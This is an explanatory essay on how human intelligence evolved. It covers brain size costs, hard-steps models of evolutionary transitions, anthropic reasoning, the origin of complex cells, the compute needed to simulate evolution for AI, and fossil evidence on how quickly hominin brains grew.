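Our ancestors' brains could have stopped growing because they reached a hard limit, or because the costs of a larger brain came to balance its benefits. Growth should slow down in either case, so it is a little puzzling that *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) found that brain growth had been accelerating in the more recent lineages. The acceleration makes more sense if the balance point kept moving as culture made a larger brain more useful.

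*Homo sapiens* had brains about as large as today's by roughly 300,000 years ago. Researchers disagree about whether brains have shrunk since. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues reported a decline that began about 3,000 years ago, and suggested that people had come to rely more on knowledge held by the group. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data the following year and found no such decline.

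Shulman's explanation is that for most of human history, the benefits of slightly more intelligence did not outweigh the drawbacks. He told Patel that doubling the brain would raise its share of the body's energy from 20 to 40 per cent. The share would actually rise to a third, because the body's total energy use would also rise, from 100 units to 120. The person would therefore need a fifth more food, which could be fatal in a famine. The same energy could also have supported the immune system, at a time when infections killed a large proportion of people, or the muscles needed to throw a spear harder.

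He also points to mutation load, the stock of harmful mutations that selection hasn't yet removed. As a rough rule, the frequency of a harmful mutation settles near the rate at which it arises, divided by the fraction by which it reduces its carriers' surviving offspring. A mutation that arises in 1 in 100,000 copies of a gene will settle at about 1 copy in 1,000 if it reduces surviving offspring by 1 per cent, and at about 1 in 100 if it reduces them by only 0.1 per cent. So if malaria killed far more people than slightly poorer thinking did, selection would have removed mutations that weakened resistance to malaria more thoroughly than those that slightly impaired the brain. This helps to explain why most people fall short of the best human minds, but it doesn't by itself explain why average brain size stopped rising.

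Birth may also limit brain size, because a human baby's head barely fits through its mother's pelvis. This makes a larger adult brain harder to evolve but doesn't rule it out, since much of the brain's growth happens after birth. Neanderthal newborns, for example, had brains about the same size as those of modern human newborns, but their brains grew faster in infancy.

Shulman also estimates how much doubling brain size would raise intelligence. He cites large studies that found a correlation of 0.25 to 0.3 between brain size and cognitive ability, and takes the standard deviation of brain size to be about 10 per cent. He counts a doubling as eight standard deviations, which at a correlation of 0.25 would raise ability by two standard deviations.

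The estimated IQ gain from doubling brain size depends on how one counts standard deviations of brain size. If each is 10 per cent of the average brain, a doubling is ten standard deviations, and IQ would rise by 2.5 to 3 standard deviations, or 38 to 45 points. If each is 10 per cent larger than the last, so that brain size compounds, a doubling is 7.3 standard deviations (1.1^7.3 ≈ 2), and IQ would rise by 1.8 to 2.2 standard deviations, or 27 to 33 points. Shulman's answer is close to the lower estimate. Either gain would be very large for a modern student, but it might not have helped a hunter-gatherer find enough extra food to feed the larger brain.

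Both estimates extrapolate the correlation far beyond the evidence. Few people have brains more than 30 per cent above the average, so nobody knows whether the relation stays linear up to 100 per cent. Part of the correlation may also come from things that affect both brain size and test scores, such as childhood nutrition, although comparisons within families suggest that part of it is causal. The data also come from people whose brains share the same basic organisation, whereas a species with a brain twice as large would probably have evolved other changes too, such as a longer childhood.

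We can test the method by applying it to a smaller brain, the chimpanzee's. A chimpanzee's brain weighs 449 g and a human's about 1,350 g, a difference of 11.6 standard deviations if each further 10 per cent in weight counts as one. The correlation puts chimpanzees about 3 to 3.5 standard deviations below the average human in intelligence, at an IQ of roughly 50 to 55. Most people with that score can hold a conversation, which no chimpanzee can do. So the correlation within our species badly underestimates the difference between species, and it could just as easily underestimate the effect of doubling the size of the brain.

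The variation in brain size among living people shows that there is no firm limit just above the average. Assuming a normal distribution, about one person in 44 has a brain at least 20 per cent larger than average, and such people generally live normal lives. Since brain size is partly heritable, selection could have raised the average if larger-brained people had consistently left more children. This supports Shulman's explanation for why human brains stopped getting larger, but there could still be a limit at a much larger size.

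### Can a niche explain any outcome?

Critics of the niche view can object that it fits whatever animals exist. Its supporters can attribute the cleverness of apes to their social life and that of octopuses to a complicated seafloor. Social life is an especially flexible explanation. In the research that Basava and colleagues review, birds in groups of 5 to 30 have relatively larger brains than solitary birds or those in big flocks, while among reptiles other than birds, solitary species have larger brains than social ones. A broad analysis of many studies found a positive link between social life and cognition, but most of its evidence came from mammals and birds.

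The complaint is fair when someone chooses the niche after seeing the animal. Amodio and colleagues' account of the lost shell is open to this complaint, because they already knew that octopuses were clever and had lost their shells. Basava and colleagues avoided part of the problem by registering their predictions before the analysis. Their prediction about habitat could have failed, but their prediction about group living was much harder to disprove because it allowed for a weak, absent or negative relation with brain size. They also used a species' depth range as a measure of habitat complexity, and found no positive link with brain size. Counting only the measures that showed a positive link would again mean choosing the explanation after seeing the result.

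For humans, *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) proposes turning each hypothesis into a model that predicts brain and body sizes over a lifetime and over evolution, then choosing between the models by how well they fit the data. This would rule out vaguely defined niches, though a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit the data even if its explanation is wrong. The results of a breeding experiment like the one that could locate a barrier in the brain would be harder to explain away. Researchers could breed guppies in tanks where food moved to a new hiding place every day and the best foragers left the most young.

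No experiment has shown that a more demanding niche could take a crow or an octopus close to human intelligence. The model behind Basava and colleagues' predictions suggests that such niches are uncommon. In its simulations, most conditions produced animals that learn mainly by themselves, and a small range produced ones that learn mainly from others. Only a narrow set led to the self-reinforcing growth of brains and culture that humans went through. But we can't infer from the simulations how often real animals meet those conditions.

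## Whether human intelligence was a fluke

The human niche may explain why our ancestors became so much cleverer than other apes, but not how lucky they were to enter it. Planets like the Earth might produce such a niche almost every time, or once in a trillion tries. The odds affect an old argument that engineers should soon be able to build a mind.

### The evolutionary argument for AI

The philosopher David Chalmers, in a version of the argument that Shulman and Bostrom quote, says that evolution produced human intelligence by ordinary mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, we probably can too before long. The argument fails if evolution needed extraordinary luck, and our existence doesn't rule out such luck because of the observation selection effect.

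Shulman and Bostrom show the size of this effect by comparing intelligence with sonar. Suppose you think it equally likely that sonar evolves on 1 per cent of planets with observers or on all of them. Finding sonar on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. Finding human intelligence on Earth gives no similar evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because every planet with observers has intelligent life, whether such planets are common or rare.

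### Contingency and convergence

Biologists were already arguing about whether human intelligence was a fluke in the 1960s, during debates over whether to search for intelligent aliens. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) summarises the arguments. George Gaylord Simpson thought that evolution depended so heavily on accidents, with no tendency towards intelligence, that anything like a human was extremely unlikely to appear elsewhere. Stephen Jay Gould later made the same point by imagining the "tape of life" replayed from the beginning. Ernst Mayr noted that of the roughly 50 billion species that have lived on Earth, only one evolved human intelligence. Simon Conway Morris drew the opposite conclusion because evolution so often finds the same solution more than once, which is known as convergence.

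Mayr's count is weaker evidence for a fluke than it looks. If every species had a 1 in 50 billion chance of evolving human intelligence, a planet with 50 billion species would still have about a 63 per cent chance of producing it at least once. The astronomer Carl Sagan objected that intelligence can be likely overall if there are many routes to it, even if each is very unlikely. Convergence shows only that evolution can readily reach the intelligence of a crow or an elephant, so it doesn't settle whether human intelligence was a fluke.

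### How hard steps would be spaced

The dates of the main events in our history provide a different kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans took about 5 billion years to appear, roughly half the Sun's lifetime. Evolution and the aging of stars are separate processes, so he saw no reason for their timescales to match. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should find ourselves on a young planet. If it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, most planets never produce it, and the lucky few that do tend to produce it late. Because humans appeared late, Carter concluded that Earth is one of those lucky few.

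His model supposes that intelligence requires n hard steps in a fixed order. Each has a small, constant chance of happening per year once the previous one is complete. Most planets run out of time, so consider only those that complete all n steps within a habitable window of length T. Because the chance per year is so small, a step is about as likely to happen in any one year as in any other. Every set of dates in the right order is therefore about equally likely, just as if someone had scattered n points at random along a line of length T. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps, which all have the same average length:

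expected gap = T ÷ (n + 1)

The final gap is the time left after intelligence appears. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it too hot for complex life in about 1 billion more, so T is 5.5 billion years. With four hard steps, the expected final gap is 1.1 billion years, and with five it is 0.9 billion, so n is about 4 or 5.

Carter first estimated one or two hard steps, because he assumed the Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned hydrogen. After climate research suggested a shorter habitable period, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) raised the estimate to between four and eight. The model also sets an upper limit on the number of steps. Robin Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21 per cent of planets with intelligent life would have produced it as early as the Earth did.

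*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) points out that researchers have used the same mathematics to model cancer since 1953. If a tumour needs n rare mutations, the chance of having all of them by age t rises in proportion to tⁿ. With four mutations, doubling the age multiplies the risk by 16. Cancer data have confirmed this kind of pattern, so the model describes at least one biological process well.

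We can't infer from the dates how hard each step was. Hanson illustrates this with a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. If we hear only about the attempts that succeed, the three slowest locks each take about a quarter of an hour, and we can't tell which is which. Even a lock that would take a million years on average would take about as long in a successful attempt.

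### When the clock started for the human step

We can use the model to ask whether human intelligence was itself a hard step. The first gap is longer than some time x only if all n points fall beyond x, which has a probability of (1 − x/T)ⁿ. Every other gap has the same distribution, so:

chance that a given gap is shorter than x = 1 − (1 − x/T)ⁿ

The table gives the result for n = 4 and three possible starting points, each the date of the previous hard step.

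| Clock starts at | Time until humans | Chance of a gap this short |
|---|---|---|
| Early animals | 550 million years | 34% |
| First primates | 70 million years | 5% |
| Split from chimpanzees | 6 million years | 0.4% |

If the last hard step before human intelligence produced animals, another one 550 million years later would not be surprising. But if a hard step produced our common ancestor with chimpanzees, a second within the next 6 million years would be a remarkable coincidence. Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer with high confidence that at most one hard step has happened since the split.

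One recent hard step is still possible, though. The 0.4 per cent is the chance of two hard steps so close together, but people sometimes mistake it for the chance that the human step was hard. Any observers who evolve through hard steps will find the last step in their recent past, because they couldn't have existed before it.

The chimpanzee split is also an arbitrary starting point. It is our most recent split from a living relative only because of which relatives happened to survive. If Neanderthals had survived, the most recent split would be well under a million years ago, and if all the other apes had died out, it would be much earlier than 6 million years ago. Neither change would affect how hard human intelligence was to evolve. Measuring from the split would make sense only if there were some reason to think that human intelligence first became possible then.

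### What our existence is evidence for

The reasoning so far rests on the assumption that our own existence is no evidence about how common intelligence is. Philosophers disagree about this, and Shulman and Bostrom examine the two leading positions.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from all observers in some chosen group, called the reference class. Suppose a fair coin toss decides how many people exist. Heads creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10, and tails creates a thousand in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Everyone would find this after heads, but only 1 per cent would after tails. Under SSA, heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails.

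Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Shulman explains the idea with a radio show that tosses a coin and rings one random number on heads or a hundred on tails. If your phone rings, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. SIA treats existing like getting a call, so in the example with the rooms, tails is 100 times as likely before you know your room number. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms then cancels this advantage, leaving heads and tails equally likely. The analogy is disputable, because a listener can notice not getting a call, but nobody can notice not having been created.

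The two principles give very different results when applied to evolution. If the reference class is civilisations, then under SSA the fact that we evolved is no evidence of how hard intelligence was to evolve, since every civilisation evolved somewhere. We have to look instead at the timing of events and at animals outside our own ancestry. SIA favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, almost regardless of the evidence. If minds like ours evolve on most planets with life, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers as there would be if they evolved on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so SIA multiplies the odds of the easy scenario by that amount. Shulman and Bostrom note that under SIA, someone whose other evidence favoured the hard scenario by a trillion trillion to one should still risk ten billion dollars to win a cent by betting that it is false.

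SIA doesn't favour the easiest scenarios, in which intelligence usually appears early and spreads between the stars, because few observers would then find themselves on an old planet in an apparently empty galaxy. But it also has consequences that few people accept, such as requiring anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us to become certain of it. Because SIA can outweigh nearly any measurement, it doesn't help much in interpreting evidence, and the fossil record matters mainly to people who reason without it.

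### Estimating the waiting times

Carter assumed that the steps were hard and asked how many there were, whereas Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose the steps and asked how long each would be expected to take. Their full list is the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence.

They started by assuming almost nothing about the waiting times. Each could be anything from a few minutes to 10¹⁹ years, with every tenfold range equally likely. They then updated these probabilities using the dates of the four steps, taking into account that we could only observe a history in which all four finished in time.

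The dates rule out short waiting times but not long ones. If complex cells took 2 billion years to appear, their expected waiting time is very unlikely to be a million years. But it could be a trillion years or a trillion trillion, because either would produce about the same dates on the few planets where intelligence evolves in time. The four-step model gave an 18 per cent probability before the update, and 0.03 per cent after it, that a planet like the Earth has more than a 1 per cent chance of producing intelligence.

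The estimated rarity of intelligence depends mainly on the longest waiting time one is willing to consider for each step. About four-tenths of the original range for each step already lay beyond the Earth's habitable lifetime. In a three-step model, the limit would have to drop to 40 billion years to give even a 10 per cent probability that intelligence evolves on more than a tenth of planets like ours. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a low limit unrealistic, since a step that needs a precise combination of rare events could take almost any length of time. That seems fair for the origin of life, where nobody knows the mechanism. It is harder to accept for the step from ape to human, because selection could act on each small improvement.

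The model can't separate that step from what came before it, because a single transition covers everything from the origin of sexual reproduction, at least 1.2 billion years ago, to the present. Animals and brains both evolved in that interval, so even if the whole transition was very unlikely, the unlikely part may have happened long before apes existed.

The model also makes a risky prediction about small, dim stars called red dwarfs, which last about a trillion years. The chance of completing several hard steps rises steeply with the time available, so a window 200 times as long as the Earth's would make four hard steps 1.6 billion times as likely (200⁴). If planets around red dwarfs were as suitable for life as ours, almost all observers should live there, but we don't. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that something makes those planets at least 10,000 times less suitable.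 If climate models showed that they were just as suitable as the Earth, the case for several hard steps would be much weaker.

### Waiting for oxygen

All these calculations assume that each step could have happened at any time after the previous one. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that the Earth's environment caused the delays. In their account, the Earth became suitable for more demanding kinds of life in stages, and each change happened fairly soon after the environment allowed it, so there may have been no hard steps at all.

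Oxygen is their main example. The early atmosphere had almost none, and a lasting trace built up only between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, after photosynthetic bacteria had been releasing it for some time. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's level. An open fire needs about 88 per cent. The air didn't stay near its modern level until 420 to 400 million years ago, when 91 per cent of the Earth's history so far had passed. The human threshold is debatable, because animals that evolved in air with less oxygen would have adapted to it, but their adaptation wouldn't change how much oxygen a fire needs.

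Mills and colleagues also doubt that an event must have been improbable because it seems to have happened only once. Other lineages may have made the same change and died out without leaving recognisable fossils, or the first to succeed may have taken all the available space and kept later ones from starting. Human intelligence could be an example of the second case, since people have driven many species extinct and may have helped to eliminate the Neanderthals.

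Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, which distinguishes several kinds of step:

- *Enable*: some condition has to change first, such as the level of oxygen.
- *Delay*: a process has to run for a roughly fixed time.
- *Try-try*: a search continues until it finds a rare solution. Carter's hard steps are slow cases of this.
- *Try-once*: a system settles permanently into one state, which may or may not be the right one.

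Hanson grants that any one of the great changes could have been waiting for its environment, but argues that this doesn't explain the overall pattern. The changes are spread fairly evenly through the Earth's history, and the time between them is similar to the time the planet has left. Hard steps predict both facts. He also argues that the universe looks empty, so something must make visible civilisations extremely rare. Without try-try steps, the remaining explanation is very unlikely try-once steps, which he says Mills and colleagues should at least have discussed.

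The even spacing is weaker evidence than he suggests. The five events that Mills and colleagues examine are life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans, and each came at least 500 million years after the one before. Random points usually cluster more than that. With five hard steps in 5.5 billion years, all four gaps would be that long only about 10 per cent of the time. The spacing is, if anything, a little too regular for the hard-step model, perhaps because people have chosen widely separated milestones from a much longer list of candidates.

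The match between the gaps and the time left isn't very striking either. The gaps average 0.84 billion years, and anything from half to twice that would probably have counted as a match. If human intelligence had been equally likely to arrive at any point in the 5.5 billion years, the chance of the time left falling in that range would be nearly a quarter.

But the late rise of oxygen doesn't show that human intelligence was easy to evolve. Suppose the window for intelligence opened 400 million years ago and will close in a billion years. If the expected waiting time was 400 million years, the Earth had a 97 per cent chance of producing intelligence in time. If it was a trillion years, the chance was about 0.14 per cent. Yet given that we must be on a planet where intelligence evolved in time, our arrival date is only about 1.3 times as likely with the shorter waiting time. Snyder-Beattie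 and colleagues found something similar when they added oxygen limits to their model. Faster steps became more plausible, but there was still a more than 60 per cent probability that the success rate was below one in a trillion.

Mills and colleagues propose looking at other planets as a better test. If there are no hard steps, telescopes should find oxygen-rich atmospheres on many Earth-like planets that are old enough. Finding no oxygen on a large sample of suitable planets would suggest that at least one step before complex life was hard. Neither result would show whether animals on those planets ever develop science.

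We also can't detect a try-once step from timing, and the lucky ancestral nervous system could be one. Suppose the first nervous system to evolve always takes over its planet, and only one design in a million can grow into a large brain. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, evolution on the lucky planets would follow the same timetable as if every design worked. The last 500 million years of brain evolution could have depended on such a fluke without the dates showing it.

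### The origin of complex cells

The origin of the complex cell is one of the best-studied candidates for a hard step. Bacteria and archaea, another group of simple microbes, have small cells without a nucleus. Animals, plants and fungi consist of eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus and usually mitochondria, the structures that supply most of their energy. Mitochondria descend from a bacterium that came to live inside another microbe, probably an archaeon. All living eukaryotes trace back to one such merger. The earliest firm evidence of eukaryotes dates from 1.6 to 1.9 billion years ago, long after life began.

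Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe two reasons to think the merger took great luck. Modern cells engulf others using elaborate machinery that only eukaryotes have, so it isn't clear how the bacterium got in. Bacteria that died inside their hosts would also have released stretches of DNA that spread into the hosts' genes and disrupted their proteins. The nucleus and other eukaryotic features protect against this, but the hosts had to evolve them before the damage wiped out their small population.

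However, an amoeba called *Paulinella* has repeated part of the merger that produced complex cells. Its ancestors took in a photosynthetic bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago, and the bacterium has since become much like the chloroplasts in plant cells, which began with a separate merger over a billion years ago. Mills and colleagues point out that only three such species of *Paulinella* are known, and that if they had lived and died out in the distant past, we would not know about them. Other complex cells produced by early mergers could have died out unnoticed in the same way. The comparison is imperfect, because *Paulinella* was already a complex cell, or eukaryote, and could engulf the bacterium, which the host that gave rise to the first complex cells may have been unable to do.

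Lack of oxygen explains some of the wait for eukaryotes, but probably not all of it. Early eukaryotes needed no more than 0.4 per cent of today's oxygen level, and perhaps far less. Oxygen had probably passed that level by 2.2 billion years ago, 300 to 600 million years before the earliest firm evidence of eukaryotes.

*The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* (Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2025) suggests that simple cells had run into a limit. The researchers compared the average lengths of genes and proteins in 6,519 species. In bacteria and archaea, nearly all of a gene codes for protein, with three DNA letters for each amino acid, so longer genes mean longer proteins. Once the average gene length passes about 1,500 letters, proteins stay at around 500 amino acids, and genes grow almost entirely by adding stretches that don't code for protein. The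 average human gene is about 68,000 letters long, so roughly 98 per cent of it is non-coding.

Muro and colleagues argue that proteins stopped getting longer because evolution could no longer find useful longer ones. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so each one added to a protein multiplies the number of possible sequences by 20. Non-coding DNA offered a way around the limit, because cells can use it to control genes and to make several proteins from one gene. In their model, the average gene was 554 letters long in the last common ancestor of all life, grew by about 0.1 per cent every million years, and reached the 1,500-letter limit after roughly a billion years. That was about 2.6 billion years ago, which is within the range of estimates for the first eukaryotes.

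This is the closest thing to a measured complexity ceiling in the history of life, and it applied to the parts of cells, long before brains existed. The dating is weaker than it looks, because the growth rate comes from comparing living groups by how long ago they split from our lineage. Bacteria count as early in that comparison, though living bacteria have been evolving for as long as we have and their genes are still short. Proteins may also have stopped growing for simpler reasons, such as the energy needed to make them and the time they take to fold. *Protein length distribution is remarkably uniform across the tree of life* reports a typical length of 270 amino acids in bacteria and 353 in eukaryotes, so proteins did become somewhat longer after the transition.

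Even if the limit was real, getting past it may not have taken luck. Hanson calls a steady growth process that arrives after a billion years a delay. If luck was involved, it was in acquiring the bacterium, which the gene model doesn't explain. Evidence that complex cells arose twice independently would count heavily against their origin being a very unlikely accident. Older fossils would be much weaker evidence, because according to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, even eukaryotes from 3 billion years ago would be compatible with an expected wait of more than a trillion years.

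For now, complex cells are a more convincing candidate for a fluke than human intelligence. Brains can grow a little at a time, but nobody has fully explained what small, useful changes could have led to the merger that produced complex cells. The intelligence of crows and octopuses isn't evidence about whether that merger was a fluke, because both inherited their cells from the same merger as we did.

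### Running evolution again on computers

Which stage of evolution depended on luck matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to get intelligence by simulating evolution. The lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's estimate of the computing power needed, 10³¹ operations per second, seems to be a thousand times too small. They allow between 1 and 10¹⁰ operations per second for each of the 10²⁵ neurons, depending on the level of detail, and the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life. That requires at least 10³⁴ operations per second.

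A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the corrected lower bound is 3 × 10⁴¹ operations in total. That is close to a figure in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI forecasting for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. For one of her benchmarks, the evolution anchor, she estimated that nervous systems have performed around 10⁴¹ operations since the first neurons. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ years to perform 10⁴¹.

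Both estimates cover the history of a single planet. If only one planet in a thousand gets from the first neurons to human intelligence, engineers would need about a thousand runs on average, which raises the estimate of 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁴. If the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, no computer will ever be fast enough. If there were two hard steps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per run, starting from scratch every time would take about a million runs, but engineers could reduce that to about 2,000 by saving the state of the simulation after the first success. They would have to recognise that success, though, and a change that makes later intelligence possible may have no obvious effect at the time.

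Luck before the first neurons doesn't change these figures. Engineers building AI don't need mitochondria, because computers run on electricity. If the unlikely step was the origin of life or of complex cells, human intelligence was a fluke from the standpoint of the young Earth, but this hardly affects the evolutionary argument for AI. Shulman and Bostrom mention one dissenter, Eric Baum, who argues that the way genomes became organised, long before brains existed, already helped evolution's later search.

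In other respects the estimates are probably too high. Natural selection didn't specifically favor intelligence, and much of it acted on other traits, such as immune defenses against constantly evolving parasites. Mutations that have always been lethal also keep recurring. An engineer could avoid that waste and reward intelligence directly. On the other hand, the estimates leave out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. This may add little if minds can evolve in simple virtual worlds, but if they need something as rich as the real world, it could take far more computation than simulating the neurons. Using real robots instead would slow evolution to its natural pace.

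The remaining worry is that evolution got lucky when the first neurons appeared or later. For example, there may have been a hard step between apes and humans, or an early nervous system may have happened to work well at large sizes. Engineers who build minds by other methods could run into the same obstacle, since a design that works well in small systems may fail to improve in large ones. But they could abandon that design and try another, whereas animals have had to keep building on the kind of neuron they inherited.

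## How sudden the rise of human intelligence was

If one lucky change produced human intelligence, ability may have jumped soon afterwards, whereas many small improvements would have raised it gradually. Intelligence leaves no fossils, so researchers rely on three indirect records: skull volume, the complexity of stone tools, and the size of the human population and its energy use.

### What counts as a burst

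In punctuated change, a trait stays about the same for a long time (stasis) and then shifts in a short burst, often when a new species splits from an old one. Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould argued in the 1970s that most species evolve this way. In gradualism, the rival view, a trait changes in one direction at a fairly steady average rate.

Steady growth can look like a burst on a long enough timescale. If our ancestors' brains tripled over 3 million years at a constant rate, they grew by about 0.04 per cent every thousand years. But on a metre-wide chart of the last 500 million years, those 3 million years take up the final 6 millimetres, and the line seems to rise straight up. A better test of punctuated change is whether the growth happened during only a small part of each species' existence.

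### Skulls from the last 3 million years

Shultz, Nelson and Dunbar (2012), in *Hominin cognitive evolution*, found both sudden and gradual growth in brain size among hominins, the species on our side of the split from chimpanzees. Brain size jumped about 1.8 million, 1 million and 100,000 years ago, and it also grew gradually within *Homo erectus* and within *Homo sapiens*, broadly defined. In Africa the growth in *Homo* was gradual, while steps about 400,000 and 100,000 years ago coincided with migrations into Eurasia. Such steps don't require brains to have evolved quickly, because brain size in a region's fossil record can jump when larger-brained newcomers replace smaller-brained locals, even if neither group is changing.

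*Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* (Shultz and Maslin, 2013) estimates that the largest step in brain size, an increase of 80 per cent, came with the appearance of *Homo erectus*. The step looks less abrupt when the earliest members of the species are considered separately. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* gives brain volumes of about 500 to 750 cc for *Homo habilis* and similar species, and 900 to 1,150 cc for most *Homo erectus*. But the Dmanisi skulls, which many researchers count as early *Homo erectus*, measure only about 550 to 775 cc. If those researchers are right, the species started with a small brain and much of the growth came later, contrary to what punctuated change predicts.

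Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018), in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, compared the two views statistically. They used skulls between 3.2 million and 500,000 years old, 94 of them according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *The progressive evolution of human brain size* (2018). After grouping the skulls into periods of 200,000 years, they fitted six models. Three were simple:

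- *Stasis*: the average varies around a fixed value.
- *Random walk*: each change is as likely to be down as up.
- *Gradualism*: changes vary in size but tend to go up.

The other three models each began with stasis and then switched once, either to a new stable level, to a random walk or to gradualism. Simple gradualism fitted by far the best and accounted for about 68 per cent of the variation. It still fitted best when the researchers left out ten badly damaged skulls.

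Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, used periods of 100,000 years and reached a different conclusion from fourteen earlier studies. He found that brain size changed little from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, increased until 1.5 million years ago, changed little again until 700,000 years ago, and then increased until about 10,000 years ago.

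These results conflict less than they seem to. Du and colleagues only tested models with at most one switch, so they did not test Gingerich's four phases. Their skull data also end soon after his second period of growth begins. Growth was uneven on Gingerich's account, but his two periods of growth lasted about 500,000 and 700,000 years, or roughly 18,000 and 26,000 generations, which is far too slow for anyone to have lived through a sudden change.

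### Growth within species and between them

The average brain size of all hominins could rise because existing species evolved larger brains, because new species with larger brains appeared, or because species with smaller brains died out. Du, quoted by ScienceAlert, compares this to a football team getting bigger because its players put on muscle, because it recruits bigger players, or because it drops the smallest ones. For example, if one species has a 500 cc brain and another has a 700 cc brain, the average is 600 cc. If the first dies out and the second's brain grows to 760 cc, the average rises by 160 cc, of which 100 cc comes from extinction and 60 cc from growth within a species.

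Du and colleagues applied this method to the fossils and attributed 88 per cent of the increase to growth within lineages when they recognised fewer species, and 64 per cent when they recognised more. The figure varies because researchers can classify a lineage whose brains slowly grew from 600 to 900 cc as one growing species or as two species with different brain sizes. Most of the rest came from the appearance of *Homo* a little over 2 million years ago and the later disappearance of small-brained relatives. Part of the apparent jump around that time was therefore a change in which species were alive.

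Smaller-brained species also tended to survive for less time. The grey ceiling hypothesis predicts that they should survive longer among apes that get no help with their young, but this comparison is a weak test of it because it covers only a few species with patchy fossil records.

Püschel and colleagues used 285 skulls covering about 7 million years. They split each skull's date into two parts, the average date for its species and the individual's difference from that average. They used the first to test whether later species had larger brains, and the second to test whether later members of the same species did. After allowing for body size, they found a clear trend only within species. The number of times a lineage had split didn't predict its brain size either, as we would expect it to if brain size changed in bursts when new species formed. Brain growth within species was faster in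 later species, and fastest in Neanderthals.

Brains also seem to have grown separately in several lineages of *Homo*. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Hervé (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, count at least three, though they call the overall trend "extremely episodic and irregular". A mutation in one lineage can't explain growth in the others. But these species were close relatives, so a lucky change in their common ancestor could have started the growth in all of them.

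### Slower than selection could manage

Du and colleagues also asked how much a brain should grow if selection favours larger ones in every generation:

growth = (1 + e × β)^t

Here β is the strength of selection, e is how readily the trait responds to it, and t is the number of generations. They took β to be 0.28, the median in a survey of many traits and species, and e to be 0.00006, based on living people. There are about 11,110 human generations in 300,000 years, so a brain should grow by a factor of (1 + 0.0000168)^11,110, or about 1.2, in that time. At that rate, it would triple in about 1.8 million years.

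In almost every period, hominin brains grew more slowly than this. To match the fossils, Du and colleagues had to halve the strength of selection, which made it too weak to distinguish from no selection. They think selection for larger brains more likely came and went, with pauses too short to show up in the fossil record.

Gingerich's figures suggest that growth stopped and started even more often. He estimates that brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next. If a standard deviation is 10 per cent of brain size, as it is in living people, that is a change of 1.5 per cent. If every change had been an increase, the brain would have tripled in about 74 generations, or 2,000 years. It actually took 3 million years, so nearly all the changes must have cancelled out.

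"Gradual" therefore describes averages over hundreds of thousands of years. A lineage whose brain grew by 10 per cent in 10,000 years and then stayed the same size for 290,000 would look the same in these data as one whose brain grew steadily throughout. The fossils are evidence against a single large jump in brain size, but brains could still have grown in many small jumps.

### Bigger bodies and two small-brained species

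Bodies grew too. *Long-term patterns of body mass and stature evolution within the hominin lineage* (Will, Pablos and Stock, 2017) reports an overall increase in body size over the last 4.4 million years, with growth in *Homo* from about 2.2 million years ago. The encephalisation quotient assumes that brain size scales with body mass to the power of 2/3. For example, if body mass rose by half, this scaling would predict a brain 31 per cent larger, so an 80 per cent rise in brain volume would be only a 37 per cent rise in relative brain size.

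Du and colleagues used absolute brain volume, because estimating body mass from bones adds error. Püschel and colleagues corrected for body mass, but 184 of their 285 skulls had no body mass estimate. They gave each of these a value drawn at random from the range for its species, taking date and region into account where they had enough fossils, and repeated this 1,000 times. They found no link between brain and body size within species, but random draws would tend to hide any such link. Large samples of living primates show only a weak link, though, so the conclusion may still be right. Among close relatives, absolute brain size is probably a better guide to general intelligence than brain size corrected for body mass.

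The small-brained *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo naledi* are harder to reconcile with steady growth in brain size. *Homo naledi* was still alive about 300,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* already had brains more than twice as large. Püschel and colleagues found that neither species changes the overall result, but both show that the trend wasn't universal.

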